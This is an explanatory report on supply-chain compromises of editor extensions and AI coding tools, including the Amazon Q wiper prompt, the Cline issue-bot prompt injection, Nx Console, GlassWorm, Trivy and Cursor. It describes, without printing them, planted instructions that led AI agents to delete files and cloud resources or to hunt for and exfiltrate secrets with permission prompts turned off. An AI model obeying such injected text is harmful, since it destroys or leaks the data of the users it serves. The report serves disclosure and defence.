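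Cline's audit of its own releases shows how much work provenance could save. To learn whether anyone had misused its marketplace tokens, Cline matched every version of its extension from about eight weeks with a tag and a release run, and found no unauthorized versions. With provenance, outsiders could have done the same check. But provenance would not have caught a poisoned cache, because a package built from planted files in Cline's own release job would still carry a valid provenance record.

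Extension marketplaces are behind npm in both respects:

- **Visual Studio Marketplace:** It has had trusted publishing since the autumn of 2026. Before that, publishers could already avoid a stored token by signing in through Microsoft's Entra ID, for which Microsoft added instructions in Visual Studio Code's *Enhance publishing guide with Entra ID authentication*. The probe-rs release job uses this method, and the project stores only two identifiers for it, neither of them secret.
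- **Open VSX:** As of May 2026 it had no equivalent, according to probe-rs, which still stores a token for it and replaces the token about once a year.
- **JetBrains Marketplace:** It appears to rely on stored credentials too. Cline keeps those for its JetBrains plugin in a separate repository, so the flaw in its main repository did not expose them.

None of the three marketplaces lists a provenance check among its pre-publication checks. Publishers can attach a provenance record to the package copy they put on GitHub, but editors install the marketplace's copy without checking for one.

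After the attack in February 2026, Cline moved its npm command-line program to trusted publishing with provenance. For the two extension registries, it reported only that it had replaced the tokens. A publisher that releases the same extension on Microsoft's marketplace and Open VSX still has to protect its Open VSX token, and users of Cursor and other forks depend on that token staying secure.

### What the safeguards cost small projects

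Required review and release approval are both designed for projects with at least two active maintainers. Someone who runs a project alone can't merge their own work under required review, because GitHub doesn't count the author's approval. They can name themselves as the release reviewer, which adds a pause and perhaps a chance to notice a release they didn't start, but this does little to stop an attacker who has taken over their account. Larger projects have enough maintainers, but these checks slow them down, and an urgent security fix has to wait for whoever is on duty.

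Trusted publishing suits a lone maintainer better than measures that require a second person. The Classmethod article describes difficulty with Microsoft's Entra ID route and notes that npm already allowed publishing without a token.

AI has probably made the shortage of reviewers worse. It has reduced the work of writing a pull request much more than the work of checking one, so a few volunteers may face more changes than they can read carefully, and a malicious change has a better chance of getting through. OpenAI could stop accepting outside code because it pays a team to write Codex, but a volunteer project that did the same would lose much of its workforce.

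Companies are also winding down some of these projects. Continue released a final version, 2.0.0, and by June 2026 its repository was unmaintained and read-only. FOSS Force (2026) reported that Google would cut off Gemini CLI's free users and individual subscribers on 18 June and offer them a proprietary replacement, Antigravity CLI. Customers with paid keys keep access, according to Google's *An important update* (2026). Support for Amazon Q's editor plugins ends on 30 April 2027, according to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer IDE plugins end of support*.

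Publishers who close a project should revoke its marketplace tokens. Abandoned extensions stay on users' machines, and a thief with a working token could still publish updates to them.

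## Incidents in which the malicious change came through the source repository

In July 2025 an intruder planted a destructive instruction in the source repository of Amazon Q, and Amazon shipped it in a public release of the extension. In February 2026 somebody published an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program, probably after manipulating an AI bot that read the project's public issues. Both companies reviewed outside contributions before merging them, but the available evidence suggests that both attackers bypassed that review.

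### The instruction planted in Amazon Q

Most of what outsiders know about the timing comes from Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity. Bargury searched GH Archive, a public log of GitHub activity. The log keeps an identifier for each commit (a saved change to the code), so Bargury could look up changes even after someone had deleted the tags pointing to them.

According to Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*, the intruder's account first appeared in Amazon's repository on the morning of Sunday 13 July 2025, with an issue that called Amazon Q deceptive and useless. That evening a second account, whose owner may have had nothing to do with the attack, added a backup file to the repository. The intruder then put the harmful instruction into that file and, twenty minutes later at 20:30 UTC, changed the packaging script so that it would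 download the altered file and build it into the extension.

The instruction was a short English prompt for Amazon's command-line AI agent, a separate program from the extension. It told the agent to delete the user's files, then find any AWS logins on the machine and use them to delete cloud resources. The intruder's code started the agent in a mode that requires no confirmation. Koi argued that the attack differs from ordinary malware, which does only what its author wrote in advance, because an agent can work out the steps itself.

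The intruder tried to hide the change in three ways. The main branch contained a download step but not the instruction, which existed only under a separate tag. The download happened only in production builds, so the project's tests never triggered it. The commit also had the same message as a real bug fix by another contributor. According to the technology news site The Stack, Bargury called the attacker sophisticated and found it odd that someone so careful had used the access to attract attention.

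Amazon released version 1.84.0 on 17 July, four days after the commit, and its build automatically included the intruder's file. Microsoft's antivirus scan evidently passed the package. People had installed Amazon Q more than 964,000 times since it joined the Marketplace, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). That total covers every version, and Koi noted that outsiders do not know how many developers received 1.84.0.

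### Conflicting accounts of the break-in

The intruder spoke to the news site 404 Media, which broke the story on 23 July, and claimed to have simply submitted a pull request and planted the code afterwards (*Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*). In further quotes from the interview on Bargury's blog (mbgsec, 2025), the intruder said they had sent the request in late June from "a random account with no existing access" and received "admin credentials on a silver platter".

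Koi took the story to mean that someone at AWS had approved a bad pull request on 13 July. It wanted to know who had reviewed the request and whether anyone had objected, and it criticized AWS for deleting the evidence.

AWS gave a different explanation on 25 July. Its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traced the break-in to an overly permissive GitHub token in the project's build configuration. The intruder obtained the token and used it to commit code directly to the repository.

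A companion bulletin from AWS (2025), AWS-2025-016, covers CodeBuild, the company's service for building and testing software. CodeBuild holds a credential for the source repository so that it can fetch the code and start builds. If it automatically built a pull request, the submitter's code could copy the credential from the build server's memory, giving the submitter whatever access the credential had. AWS found that an attacker had done this to two of its repositories, one containing Amazon Q and one for its .NET development kit.

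AWS was already testing every pull request this way in 2024, so the vulnerability had probably existed for at least a year. The bulletin credits researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences with demonstrating the technique, so AWS was not the only one to find that it worked.

The intruder's story and AWS's explanation fit together better than they first seem to. An outsider who opened a pull request and got a write token from an automatic build could fairly say that Amazon had handed over the credentials. If that is what happened, no maintainer had to approve or merge the change, so Koi's question about who approved it has no answer.

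Bargury could not find the June pull request. GH Archive held no activity by the intruder's account in the repository that month, and in a second post on mbgsec (2025) Bargury reported no deleted pull requests from June. This does not refute the intruder's claim, because they had spoken of a random account, which may not have been the one they used in July. The Stack also described how attackers exploit the CodeBuild flaw without leaving an obvious trace. They open a harmless-looking pull request, add the malicious code just long enough for a build to run it, then overwrite that part of the history. Such a pull request could still be in the repository, looking harmless.

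Bargury found one sign of preparation. On 13 June, the intruder's account had created a repository to experiment with signing in to an AWS role named after CodeWhisperer, Amazon Q's earlier name. Bargury examined the repository a day before the account and its repositories disappeared from GitHub.

AWS's explanation is the most detailed and probably correct, but it depends on records that outsiders cannot check. Bargury asked AWS to publish the pull requests used to steal the tokens, to list the token's permissions, and to state how long its repositories had been vulnerable. Bargury also believed that the flaw had affected more than the two repositories AWS named.

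Later findings lend that suspicion some support. In July 2025, AWS advised its customers to stop building untrusted contributions automatically and suggested, among other methods, a filter that lets only trusted accounts start a build. Wiz's *CodeBreach* then described a related weakness in other AWS repositories, which had remained open to a similar attack after the Amazon Q incident. In response, AWS (2026) told customers to check that such filters admit only the listed accounts. It also audited all its open-source repositories and found no sign that anyone else had exploited the weakness.

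### Whether the malicious code ran

AWS wrote that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from executing. Koi wrote, "It worked." *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (Toulas, 2025) mentions reports that the code had executed but caused no harm.

An entry in the US government's vulnerability database could reconcile these claims. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail*, the injected code runs when the extension starts, but the syntax error prevents it from successfully calling the command-line agent. The agent would therefore never have received the instruction. AWS assigned the vulnerability its number and may well have supplied the description, so this evidence is not fully independent, but it agrees with what users reported.

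Koi's claim makes sense only if "worked" means that the intruder got the instruction into a public release. Koi attributed the lack of damage to luck and named no user who had lost anything. It also reported that, according to Amazon, the whole extension was "non-functional" at the time, and asked why a broken product was on the Marketplace. AWS's bulletin says only that the malicious code failed.

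Corey Quinn, a commentator on Amazon's cloud business, questioned how AWS could know that no customer had suffered. The instruction told the agent to log its deletions in a file on the user's machine, where Amazon would not see them. This is a fair objection to any claim based on Amazon's monitoring, but AWS based its conclusion mainly on the code. A syntax error in the released file should break the call on every machine that runs it.

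The intruder told 404 Media that the defect was deliberate, meant as a warning and to see whether Amazon would admit to poor security. It is impossible to tell from the code whether that is true. The same access would have let them ship a working version of the malicious change, and Amazon's pre-release checks would have been no more likely to stop it.

### When AWS noticed and when it told users

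AWS has not published the date it found the commit. In a revised version of its first bulletin, quoted in AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q*, AWS said that security researchers reported a possible unapproved change and that its security team then found the commit through "deeper forensic analysis". The discovery therefore seems to have started with an outside report rather than one of Amazon's own checks.

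The repository's history shows that a pull request removed the intruder's download step late on 18 July. It had three reviewers, which Bargury found unusual compared with neighbouring requests, so somebody at AWS evidently knew by then that the intruder's change was serious. AWS also changed its contribution guidelines that day, according to Koi and to Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant*, but neither specified which rules had changed.

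| Time (UTC) | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July 2025, 20:30 | The intruder changes the packaging script | Zenity Labs |
| 17 July, 20:29 | Amazon releases version 1.84.0 | Zenity Labs |
| 18 July | AWS changes its contribution guidelines | Koi, Tom's Hardware |
| 18 July, 23:21 | A pull request removes the download step | Zenity Labs |
| 19 July, 03:58 | Amazon releases version 1.85.0 | Zenity Labs |
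| 23 July, 14:02 | 404 Media publishes its story | Zenity Labs |
| 24 July, 01:00 | AWS publishes its first bulletin | AWS |
| 26 July, 01:00 | AWS adds the token explanation and publishes the CodeBuild bulletin | AWS, AWS |

Based on these times, the replacement came about 31 hours after the bad release. CyberInsider gave the period as 48 hours or more, and Koi counted five days, apparently starting from the commit. The repository history contradicts Toulas's report that Amazon learned of the problem on 23 July and released the fix a day later. AWSInsider dated the bulletin 19 July, but AWS's page gives the evening of 23 July, Pacific time.

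AWS replaced version 1.84.0 nearly five days before it told users about the malicious code, and the press reported it about eleven hours before AWS did. In its bulletin, AWS told customers that they had to update, but a spokesperson told journalists that running version 1.85 was "an added precaution". AWS initially described the incident as an attempted modification. Two days later, it confirmed that it had distributed the malicious code and asked customers to remove every copy of 1.84.0, including copies in forks of the extension.

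In the meantime, automatic updates would have moved many users to 1.85.0 without their knowing why, but a developer who had turned updates off had no reason to act until the bulletin appeared. The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* notes that an earlier notice would have let customers search their computers for signs of trouble. A former AWS manager told the publication that the silence was arguably a worse mistake than the malicious code. AWS's spokespeople would not explain the delay on the record.

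Before 23 July, AWS could have told people to stop using 1.84.0 without describing how the intruder got in, which is roughly what it did that day. It may have waited to avoid drawing attention to the CodeBuild weakness, which affected customers in every AWS region, before it had added protection.

### The checks that Amazon's intruder avoided

Amazon had automated tests and human review for contributions to the extension. If AWS's account is right, the intruder got the token through the tests and used it to bypass the review. The release process provided no further check. The commit was in the repository for four days, and AWS built and published the extension from it without anyone noticing that the packaging script now downloaded a replacement for one of the extension's files.

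Matt Moore of Chainguard, a company that sells software supply-chain security, told The Stack that enforced branch rules, signed commits or short-lived credentials might have made the attack impossible. GitHub already offers most of these settings to any project. Bargury still lists how the commit reached the main branch as unsolved. It is not publicly known whether Amazon had no rule requiring review there or had one that the token could bypass.

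The case shows that one token with excessive permissions on a build server can be enough to put an outsider's code into a major company's extension. It provides little evidence of how common such tokens are. It also doesn't show whether a reviewer would have caught the change, because the intruder had disguised it as a routine fix and nobody seems to have reviewed it before the release.

### Cline's issue bot and the unauthorized release

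On 21 December 2025, Cline added an issue-sorting bot that ran Anthropic's Claude. Outsiders could try to give the bot instructions through an issue title. Adnan Khan, the researcher who reported the flaw, tried this on a private test copy of the repository, and the model ran the planted command in every attempt (Khan, *Clinejection*, 2026).

From there an attacker could use the shared cache to reach the publishing tokens in the nightly release job. Cline told Khan that requiring a maintainer's approval for production releases had reduced the exposure. But the nightly job ran on a schedule, at about 2 a.m. UTC, and its tokens had the same publishing access. On Microsoft's marketplace and Open VSX, the token for Cline's nightly version could also publish the production version, because both came from the same publisher. On npm, the two versions of the command-line program shared a package.

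After the private report of 1 January 2026, Khan followed up on 8 January, wrote to Cline's chief executive on 18 January, and sent a last email on 7 February, but got no useful reply. Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes of Khan's public post on 9 February.

By then someone may already have broken in. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly release jobs had failed in an unusual way that matched the traces left by a tool Khan had written and released to demonstrate this kind of attack. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan to say they had working npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every publishing token and that users did not need to do anything.

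According to Rizwan, Cline staff had deleted the wrong npm token, then checked a management page that showed no active tokens. The exposed token still worked but did not appear on that page. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous release only in an added installation step that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline published a clean version at 11:23. OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, records that Cline marked 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the incident did not affect Cline's editor extensions.

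The attacker skipped the release approval, which applied to Cline's own release process, by uploading the 2.3.0 package directly with the token. Reviewing the source code would not have helped either, since Cline checked every commit to its main branch from the period and found none that it had not authorized. The attacker seems to have needed the repository only to reach the credentials.

It is less certain whether the attacker got the tokens through the bot. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as a fact that the attacker used the flaw Khan had described. Khan writes only that the publisher of 2.3.0 was "presumably" someone who had exploited it, and notes that the failed nightly jobs do not show how the intruder first got in. The bot was the most obvious route, and the anonymous email suggests that somebody had taken the tokens before Cline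 replaced them, but a token that leaked in some other way would also have worked on 17 February.

The email was right that the npm token still worked. It was wrong about the Open VSX token, according to Cline, which said it had replaced that token on 9 February. If the attacker already had the extension tokens when the nightly jobs failed, they had about a week to send a malicious update to Cline's editor users. Khan cited a Cline announcement of five million installations. No one sent such an update, but Cline's audit of its extension releases can't show whether the attacker failed to get the tokens or chose not to use them.

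Cline has since ruled out command access for any future bot that sorts issues. Its staff must also test that a revoked credential no longer works, instead of relying on a dashboard.

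## Incidents in which stolen credentials published the malicious version

An attacker who holds a publisher's credentials can release a malicious version directly, whereas the intruder who attacked Amazon Q had to wait for Amazon to release the altered code. In the best-documented example, an attacker published version 18.95.0 of Nx Console on 18 May 2026. Nx Console is a general developer tool, not an AI assistant, but the malicious version also collected Claude Code settings. Hsu (2026) gave the Nx team's own account in *Postmortem* three days after the release.

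### A token stolen seven days earlier

The attack started with TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries. On 11 May, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm. At 20:43, an Nx contributor used the package installer pnpm to install the dependencies of a project outside the company. These included a TanStack package, and pnpm fetched a malicious version published 77 minutes earlier. It ran a program that searched the computer for credentials and took the contributor's token for GitHub's command-line tool.

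To prevent this, the project had configured pnpm to refuse any package version less than seven days old. But the project required pnpm 10.14, which silently ignores settings it doesn't recognize, and pnpm has supported this one only since version 10.16. A two-hour delay, the wait VS Code later adopted for extensions, would have blocked the package, but a one-hour delay would have let it through, although Hsu wrote that any delay would have blocked it. The Nx team now advises other projects to require a recent pnpm and to make their builds fail if an older one is in use.

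GitHub's command-line tool stores its token where any program running under the same user account can get it, and Nx could not establish exactly how the malware got it. The team's practice was to keep the token in the password manager 1Password, which supplies it only when a command needs it. Nobody checked whether contributors did this, and the one whose token was stolen had not. Nx has since banned direct use of the tool. A password manager is only a partial defence, because the code that the attacker later put into Nx Console also tried to read 1Password if the user had an open session.

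The attacker was using the token within a minute of the installation. They pushed a commit that added a workflow for copying the organization's secrets, and forged the commit's author to look like a trusted bot. They then deleted the records of workflow runs in several repositories. TanStack's compromise became public about three and a half hours later. Nx saw the news, but its repositories were clean, and it did not realize that a contributor had installed the package elsewhere.

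The attacker came back on 15 May with different software, which Hsu thought might mean that somebody had sold the token or that a second person was involved. Nx's logs last show the token in use just after midnight on 16 May. But *Nx Console VS Code Extension Compromised* (Kurmi, 2026), an analysis from the security vendor StepSecurity, attributes a later commit to the same token. The attacker pushed that commit to Nx's main repository at 03:18 on 18 May, about nine hours before the release. Either Nx's search of its logs missed some activity, or the attacker had a second credential by then.

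The evidence was in GitHub's audit log for a week. Hsu wrote that monitoring the log would have prevented the attack, but that feeding it into a monitoring system requires enterprise-level infrastructure, which most teams don't run. Nx now monitors the log for suspicious events such as deleted workflow runs.

### Malicious packages with valid provenance

TanStack used trusted publishing, and its packages carried provenance records, but the attack got past both safeguards. The attacker never stole an npm token, according to a copy of TanStack's account in traeai's *Postmortem* (2026).

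SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used provenance standard, set out the steps of the attack. The attacker opened a pull request, and one of TanStack's workflows ran its code inside the trusted repository. That code planted altered files in a cache that the release workflow also used. When the release workflow next ran, the planted files read the workflow's short-lived identity token from the build server's memory and published straight to npm, skipping the workflow's conditions for publishing. Nobody had modified the workflow itself, according to the vulnerability description in Debian's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026). Attackers could have used a shared cache against Cline in a similar way, although nobody has shown that they did.

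The provenance on the 84 malicious versions correctly identified the repository and workflow, because the attacker had published from inside TanStack's release job. Checking it would have revealed nothing wrong. Provenance identifies the job that produced a package, but it can't establish that the maintainers intended everything that ran in that job. Trusted publishing has a similar gap, because an attacker inside the job can use its short-lived credential immediately.

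Hsu concluded that a delay was the only defence left to people who install packages. That may be a little strong, since a good scanner can also recognize malware, but a delay does not depend on anyone recognizing the malware in the first hour. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) noted that the attacker published all 84 versions in six minutes.

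Kurmi also found that the malware in Nx Console contained functions to obtain signing certificates and generate provenance records. With an identity token stolen from a build server, the attackers could use these functions to publish more npm packages that looked properly verified.

### How one person's access became a release

Until the attack, any core contributor could publish a new version of Nx Console without a second person's approval. Nx already required that approval for its main projects, including its command-line program, and Hsu called the omission an oversight. It was a serious one because, as Kurmi pointed out, attackers had already compromised Nx's npm packages in August 2025.

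The accounts differ on how the attacker used this access. According to Nx's security advisory, quoted in Help Net Security's *GitHub, Grafana Labs breaches traced back to TanStack supply chain compromise* (2026), the stolen GitHub credentials let the attacker run workflows in the repository as a contributor. Kurmi writes that the attacker built the package on their own machine and uploaded it with a stolen marketplace token. Both accounts can be true, since the attacker could have run a workflow to read the marketplace token and then uploaded the package from elsewhere.

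If that is what happened, an approval rule would have helped only if Nx had stored the marketplace token so that workflows couldn't read it without approval. A secret stored in the ordinary way is available to other workflows in the repository, including one that an intruder has just added. Hsu listed the missing approval as one of four causes and argued that removing any one of them would have stopped the attack. Nx now requires someone other than the person who started an Nx Console release to approve it. It has also switched its other repositories that can publish packages to npm's trusted publishing.

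### Two scans and an email

The attacker uploaded the malicious version to Microsoft's marketplace and Open VSX at 12:30 UTC. It passed Microsoft's automated checks, which Hsu described as covering the signature, the manifest and basic malware. Open VSX's new scan finished in three minutes and found no reason to hold the version back, so it went live there at 12:33.

Kurmi's analysis suggests why neither registry caught it. The attacker had added less than three kilobytes to the extension's main file, which was already compressed and hard to read. When a developer opened a project, the extension downloaded the rest of the malicious code, about 500 kilobytes, from Nx's official GitHub repository, where the attacker had left it in a commit that belonged to no branch. A scanner that examined the package would have found a developer tool downloading something from its own maker's repository.

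The downloaded code also stopped if the computer had fewer than four processors, as many small virtual machines do. The extension could therefore have appeared normal when tested in a sandbox like the one Microsoft uses.

An Nx maintainer noticed the malicious version because Microsoft's marketplace automatically emails publishers whenever somebody uploads a new version. The email arrived at 12:36, and the maintainer, who was not expecting a release, withdrew the version from that marketplace at 12:47. Open VSX sends no such email. The maintainer thought to check it only after dealing with Microsoft's marketplace, and the version stayed on Open VSX until 13:09.

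The exposure window, the time during which people could install the malicious version, was therefore about 18 minutes on Microsoft's marketplace and 36 on Open VSX. OSV's vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-48027* (2026), gives the same figures but dates the release to 19 May, a day late. Hsu's summary and Kurmi both give 11 minutes for Microsoft's marketplace, but that is the time from the email to the withdrawal. Kurmi, writing on the day of the attack, also reported that Open VSX was unaffected, which the registry's download data contradicts.

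Hsu acknowledged that much of this was luck. The email was identical to the notice for a legitimate release, and the maintainer could easily have missed it. It would probably have drawn less attention in the middle of the night or on a day when the team was planning a release. A user reported the unexpected version on GitHub during the exposure window, but the maintainers didn't see the report until well after they had withdrawn the version. Open VSX could easily close this gap by sending its own email.

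Nx published its advisory at 17:01, less than four and a half hours after the email. AWS had taken nearly five days to tell users about the Amazon Q compromise.

### How many developers received it

| Figure | Who counted | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | Microsoft | Installations of version 18.95.0 from its marketplace |
| 41 | Open VSX | Downloads during the 36 minutes, from 21 internet addresses |
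| About 6,000 | Nx | Times the extension started while at version 18.95.0 |

Microsoft's figure looks far too low for an extension with 2.2 million installations. Hsu suspected that it might leave out updates to existing installations, though the team wasn't sure. If it does, it misses nearly all the users who would have received the malicious version.

The Nx figure may instead be too high, because a developer who opened the editor several times could be counted more than once. Jeff Cross, Nx's chief executive, nevertheless wrote of "potentially over 6k installs", as quoted in CyberScoop's *GitHub says internal repositories were impacted in poisoned VS Code extension attack*. The advisory referred more cautiously to thousands of affected users.

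The Open VSX count is also hard to interpret because Cursor and some other editors fetch extensions through their own servers or mirrors, so a single registry download could in principle have supplied many people. The total is most likely between the high hundreds and a few thousand, but none of the three figures measures it directly. Nx advised everyone who had automatic updates switched on during the exposure window to assume that attackers had compromised their machine.

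The malware collected credentials for GitHub, npm, cloud services and secret stores. Kurmi also found that it targeted Claude Code's settings file, and thought it might be one of the first supply-chain attacks built to harvest an AI assistant's credentials and configuration. Hsu's list of what the malware took doesn't mention Claude Code, so this detail depends on StepSecurity's analysis of the code.

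### The breach at GitHub

A GitHub employee was among those who received the malicious version. GitHub detected the compromise of the employee's device the same day, 18 May, and replaced its most important secrets that day and the next. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) described the attackers' claim of about 3,800 copied repositories as "directionally consistent" with the company's findings.

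TeamPCP, a criminal group that specializes in attacks on open-source tools, claimed responsibility and offered to sell the stolen data for at least $50,000, according to The Next Web's *GitHub confirms hackers stole thousands of internal code repositories*. GitHub found no sign that the attackers had reached customers' own repositories, but some of its internal ones contained customer information, such as excerpts from support conversations.

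The theft also led GitHub to announce on 26 May that it was replacing the key it uses to sign updates to GitHub Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that companies run on their own machines. GitHub described the replacement as a precaution. Customers had to install the new public key before they could install any later update.

The English text of GitHub's statement mentions only a poisoned third-party VS Code extension. The Japanese version, *調査報告：GitHub Enterprise Serverサイニングキーローテーション* (Wales, 2026), links that phrase to Nx Console's security advisory. Help Net Security reported that Alexis Wales, GitHub's chief information security officer, had also publicly named the extension, while Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Breach Traced to Malicious 'Nx Console' VS Code Extension* attributes the confirmation to Cross. By 29 May, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) stated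 the connection as fact. GitHub promised a fuller report when its investigation ends.

Two days earlier, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added the malicious version to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, with 10 June as the deadline for action (NVD, 2026). The Canadian alert went further than Nx and advised organizations with high security needs to turn off automatic extension updates and allow only approved developer tools. These measures would have protected them on 18 May, but would also delay legitimate security fixes.

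The attack on TanStack also spread to other organizations by routes other than Nx. The Hacker News (2026) listed OpenAI, Mistral AI and Grafana Labs among those affected. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, noticed the attack on 11 May and replaced many of its tokens the same week, but it missed one, which the attackers used to copy the company's code. They demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay.

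In September, the security company CrowdSec disclosed that someone had used a token linked to the TanStack attack to copy about 170 private repositories through a former employee's account (The Hacker News, *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub*, 2026). A single unrevoked credential exposed both companies, and the former employee's account should presumably have lost its access when they left.

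### GlassWorm and the leaked Open VSX tokens

Open VSX had dealt with stolen publishing tokens seven months before the Nx Console incident. In October 2025, Wiz told the Eclipse Foundation that publishers had accidentally exposed some of their tokens. The foundation confirmed a small number of leaks, attributed them to developers' mistakes rather than a break-in at the registry, and revoked the affected tokens.

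At about the same time, Koi reported that somebody had been publishing malicious versions of extensions on Open VSX. Koi named the campaign GlassWorm because the attackers had written part of their code in invisible Unicode characters, which looked like blank space in an editor. The foundation later confirmed that the attackers had used some of the leaked tokens.

Koi called GlassWorm a self-propagating worm. The malware stole npm, GitHub and Open VSX credentials, which an attacker needs to infect more packages and extensions. The Eclipse Foundation disagreed with this description, saying that the stolen credentials could extend the attackers' reach but that the malware did not spread by itself through systems or users' machines.

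The foundation's narrower description seems safer, because malware can steal a publishing token without automatically publishing with it. Mini Shai-Hulud, the malware behind the TanStack attack, is closer to a worm in the usual sense. Help Net Security described it as stealing credentials from build systems and using them to publish infected versions of other packages.

Koi and the foundation also disagreed about the number of victims. Koi counted about 35,800 installations, but the foundation replied that this was too high because bots had inflated the downloads. As with Nx Console, the registry's download count was poor evidence of how many people the attack had reached.

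The foundation declared the incident contained on 21 October and said it would shorten the default lifetime of its tokens and revoke them faster when somebody reported a leak. It also worked with Microsoft to give new tokens a recognizable prefix, so that scanning tools can find any that a developer publishes by mistake. Its other main promise was to scan extensions at publication, which led to the checks that Open VSX introduced in early 2026.

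These reforms shorten the time a leaked token is useful but don't remove the need to store tokens. GlassWorm returned in early November, when Koi found three more infected extensions on Open VSX, with roughly 10,000 downloads in total.

### The takeover of an established publisher

On 30 January 2026, malicious versions of four extensions appeared on Open VSX under the publisher name oorzc. The security company Socket, which reported the attack, linked the code to GlassWorm. The extensions were ordinary developer utilities, some more than two years old, and had over 22,000 downloads before the attack. Open VSX's security team thought the likely cause was a leaked token or other unauthorized access.

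The publisher's extensions had worked for years, so users had no reason to distrust them, which made the attack more dangerous. Open VSX's new scans were also not yet scheduled to block uploads.

It is not publicly known whether the attackers got the credential from an earlier GlassWorm victim. If they did, the foundation's point that GlassWorm did not spread by itself would offer little reassurance, because stolen tokens work until someone revokes them.

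### The Trivy extension and local AI assistants

Trivy is an open-source program from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities, and Aqua also offers it as an editor extension. On 27 and 28 February 2026, an attacker published two unauthorized versions of that extension, 1.8.12 and 1.8.13, on Open VSX.

Socket found that the added code relied mostly on the developer's AI coding assistants to find data to steal. It looked for assistants installed as command-line programs, including Claude, Codex, Gemini, GitHub Copilot and Kiro. It started them with options that turn off permission requests and gave them a long instruction in English to search the machine for sensitive information. In the second version, the instruction told the assistant to put its findings in a new repository on the developer's GitHub account.

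Like the attack on Amazon Q, this one relied on an AI agent to carry out a planted instruction. Amazon Q's intruder targeted Amazon's own agent, while the Trivy extension could use whichever assistant it found. A malware scan was unlikely to flag either instruction, and Open VSX's new scans were probably not yet blocking uploads.

According to Aqua, the attacker had exploited a workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository and stolen a token with broad access. Aqua removed the malicious extension, revoked the token used to publish it, and advised users to uninstall the affected version and replace any credentials on their machines.

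Aqua then replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and later concluded that this had let the attackers keep some access. In March the attackers used that access to compromise the Trivy scanner itself. The Next Web attributed this second attack to TeamPCP, the group that later claimed the GitHub breach, and reported that it ended in the theft of 92 gigabytes of data from the European Commission.

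## The October 2026 incident in which Cursor's marketplace served altered copies of Claude Code

On 29 October 2026, somebody spread malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension by putting altered files into a store of extensions that Cursor runs for its own users. They published nothing, and the extension that Anthropic had released on Open VSX did not change. The attackers who targeted Nx Console and Trivy, by contrast, published new versions in the publishers' names.

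### Cursor's own copy of Open VSX

Open VSX became the default source for Cursor's marketplace in June 2025, according to SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft*. But users receive Cursor's copies of the extensions. Cursor's *安全*, the Chinese version of its security page, lists the addresses from which the editor gets extensions, and all of them lead to Cursor's own servers or storage. Cursor caches packages there, so it can deliver the same file many times without going back to the registry.

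Those copies can lag behind the registry even without an attack. In February 2026, Cursor still could not install one extension three days after its maker published it on Open VSX, according to the forum thread *Extension published recently on Open VSX will not install in IDE*.

Cursor also decides for itself which publishers to mark as verified. In 2025, JBL_Sonar pointed out in *Extension publisher verified on OpenVSX not showing as such in Cursor* that SonarSource, which makes code-checking tools, was verified on Open VSX but not in Cursor. Staff replied that Cursor has its own verification process, and then marked SonarSource as verified. Users therefore depend on Cursor for both the verification badge and the file they install.

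### From a supplier's key to the cache

On 13 November, Cursor updated its original notice with an explanation of the attack, which it traced to Fireworks AI, a company it used to train and run AI models. Cursor had issued Fireworks an access key to a cloud storage space where the two companies shared data. According to Cursor, Fireworks exposed the key and an attacker used it to copy the data. The key gave read-only access, but Lazzaroni (2026) explained in *Cursor victime d'une cyberattaque* that this only stops someone from changing the files.

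Fireworks had two breaches that month. In early October, attackers used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. The second breach came through a cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' machines. The Russian business outlet Инк, citing a statement by Fireworks, reported that the provider had a security problem on 23 October and that intruders entered Fireworks' development systems the next day. Uber and Notion also lost data.

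It is unclear which breach exposed Cursor's key. If it was the second, the intruder needed only five days to get from Fireworks to Cursor's extension cache.

The shared storage held records of sessions with Cursor's coding agents, mostly from 2025. The records came from users who had not switched on Privacy Mode, a setting that keeps their data out of model training. Some contained API credentials that nobody had removed. Credentials are easy to leave in such records, which can include any key the agent read or the user pasted in.

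Cursor said that session records were exposed for fewer than 0.05% of users and API credentials were compromised for fewer than 0.01% of customers, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l'origine d'une cyberattaque* (2026). Lazzaroni gives the first figure as a share of users without Privacy Mode, which would mean fewer people. With the compromised credentials, the attacker got into several online services that Cursor's staff used and could reach archived source code, customer support emails, and credentials that customers had sent to the support team.

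After its monitoring detected unauthorized activity, Cursor revoked the Fireworks key, replaced exposed credentials and temporarily switched off some internal services. But the attacker already had another credential that gave access to the marketplace, according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*. Earlier in the year, Aqua had not fully replaced its credentials, which left attackers a similar opening into Trivy.

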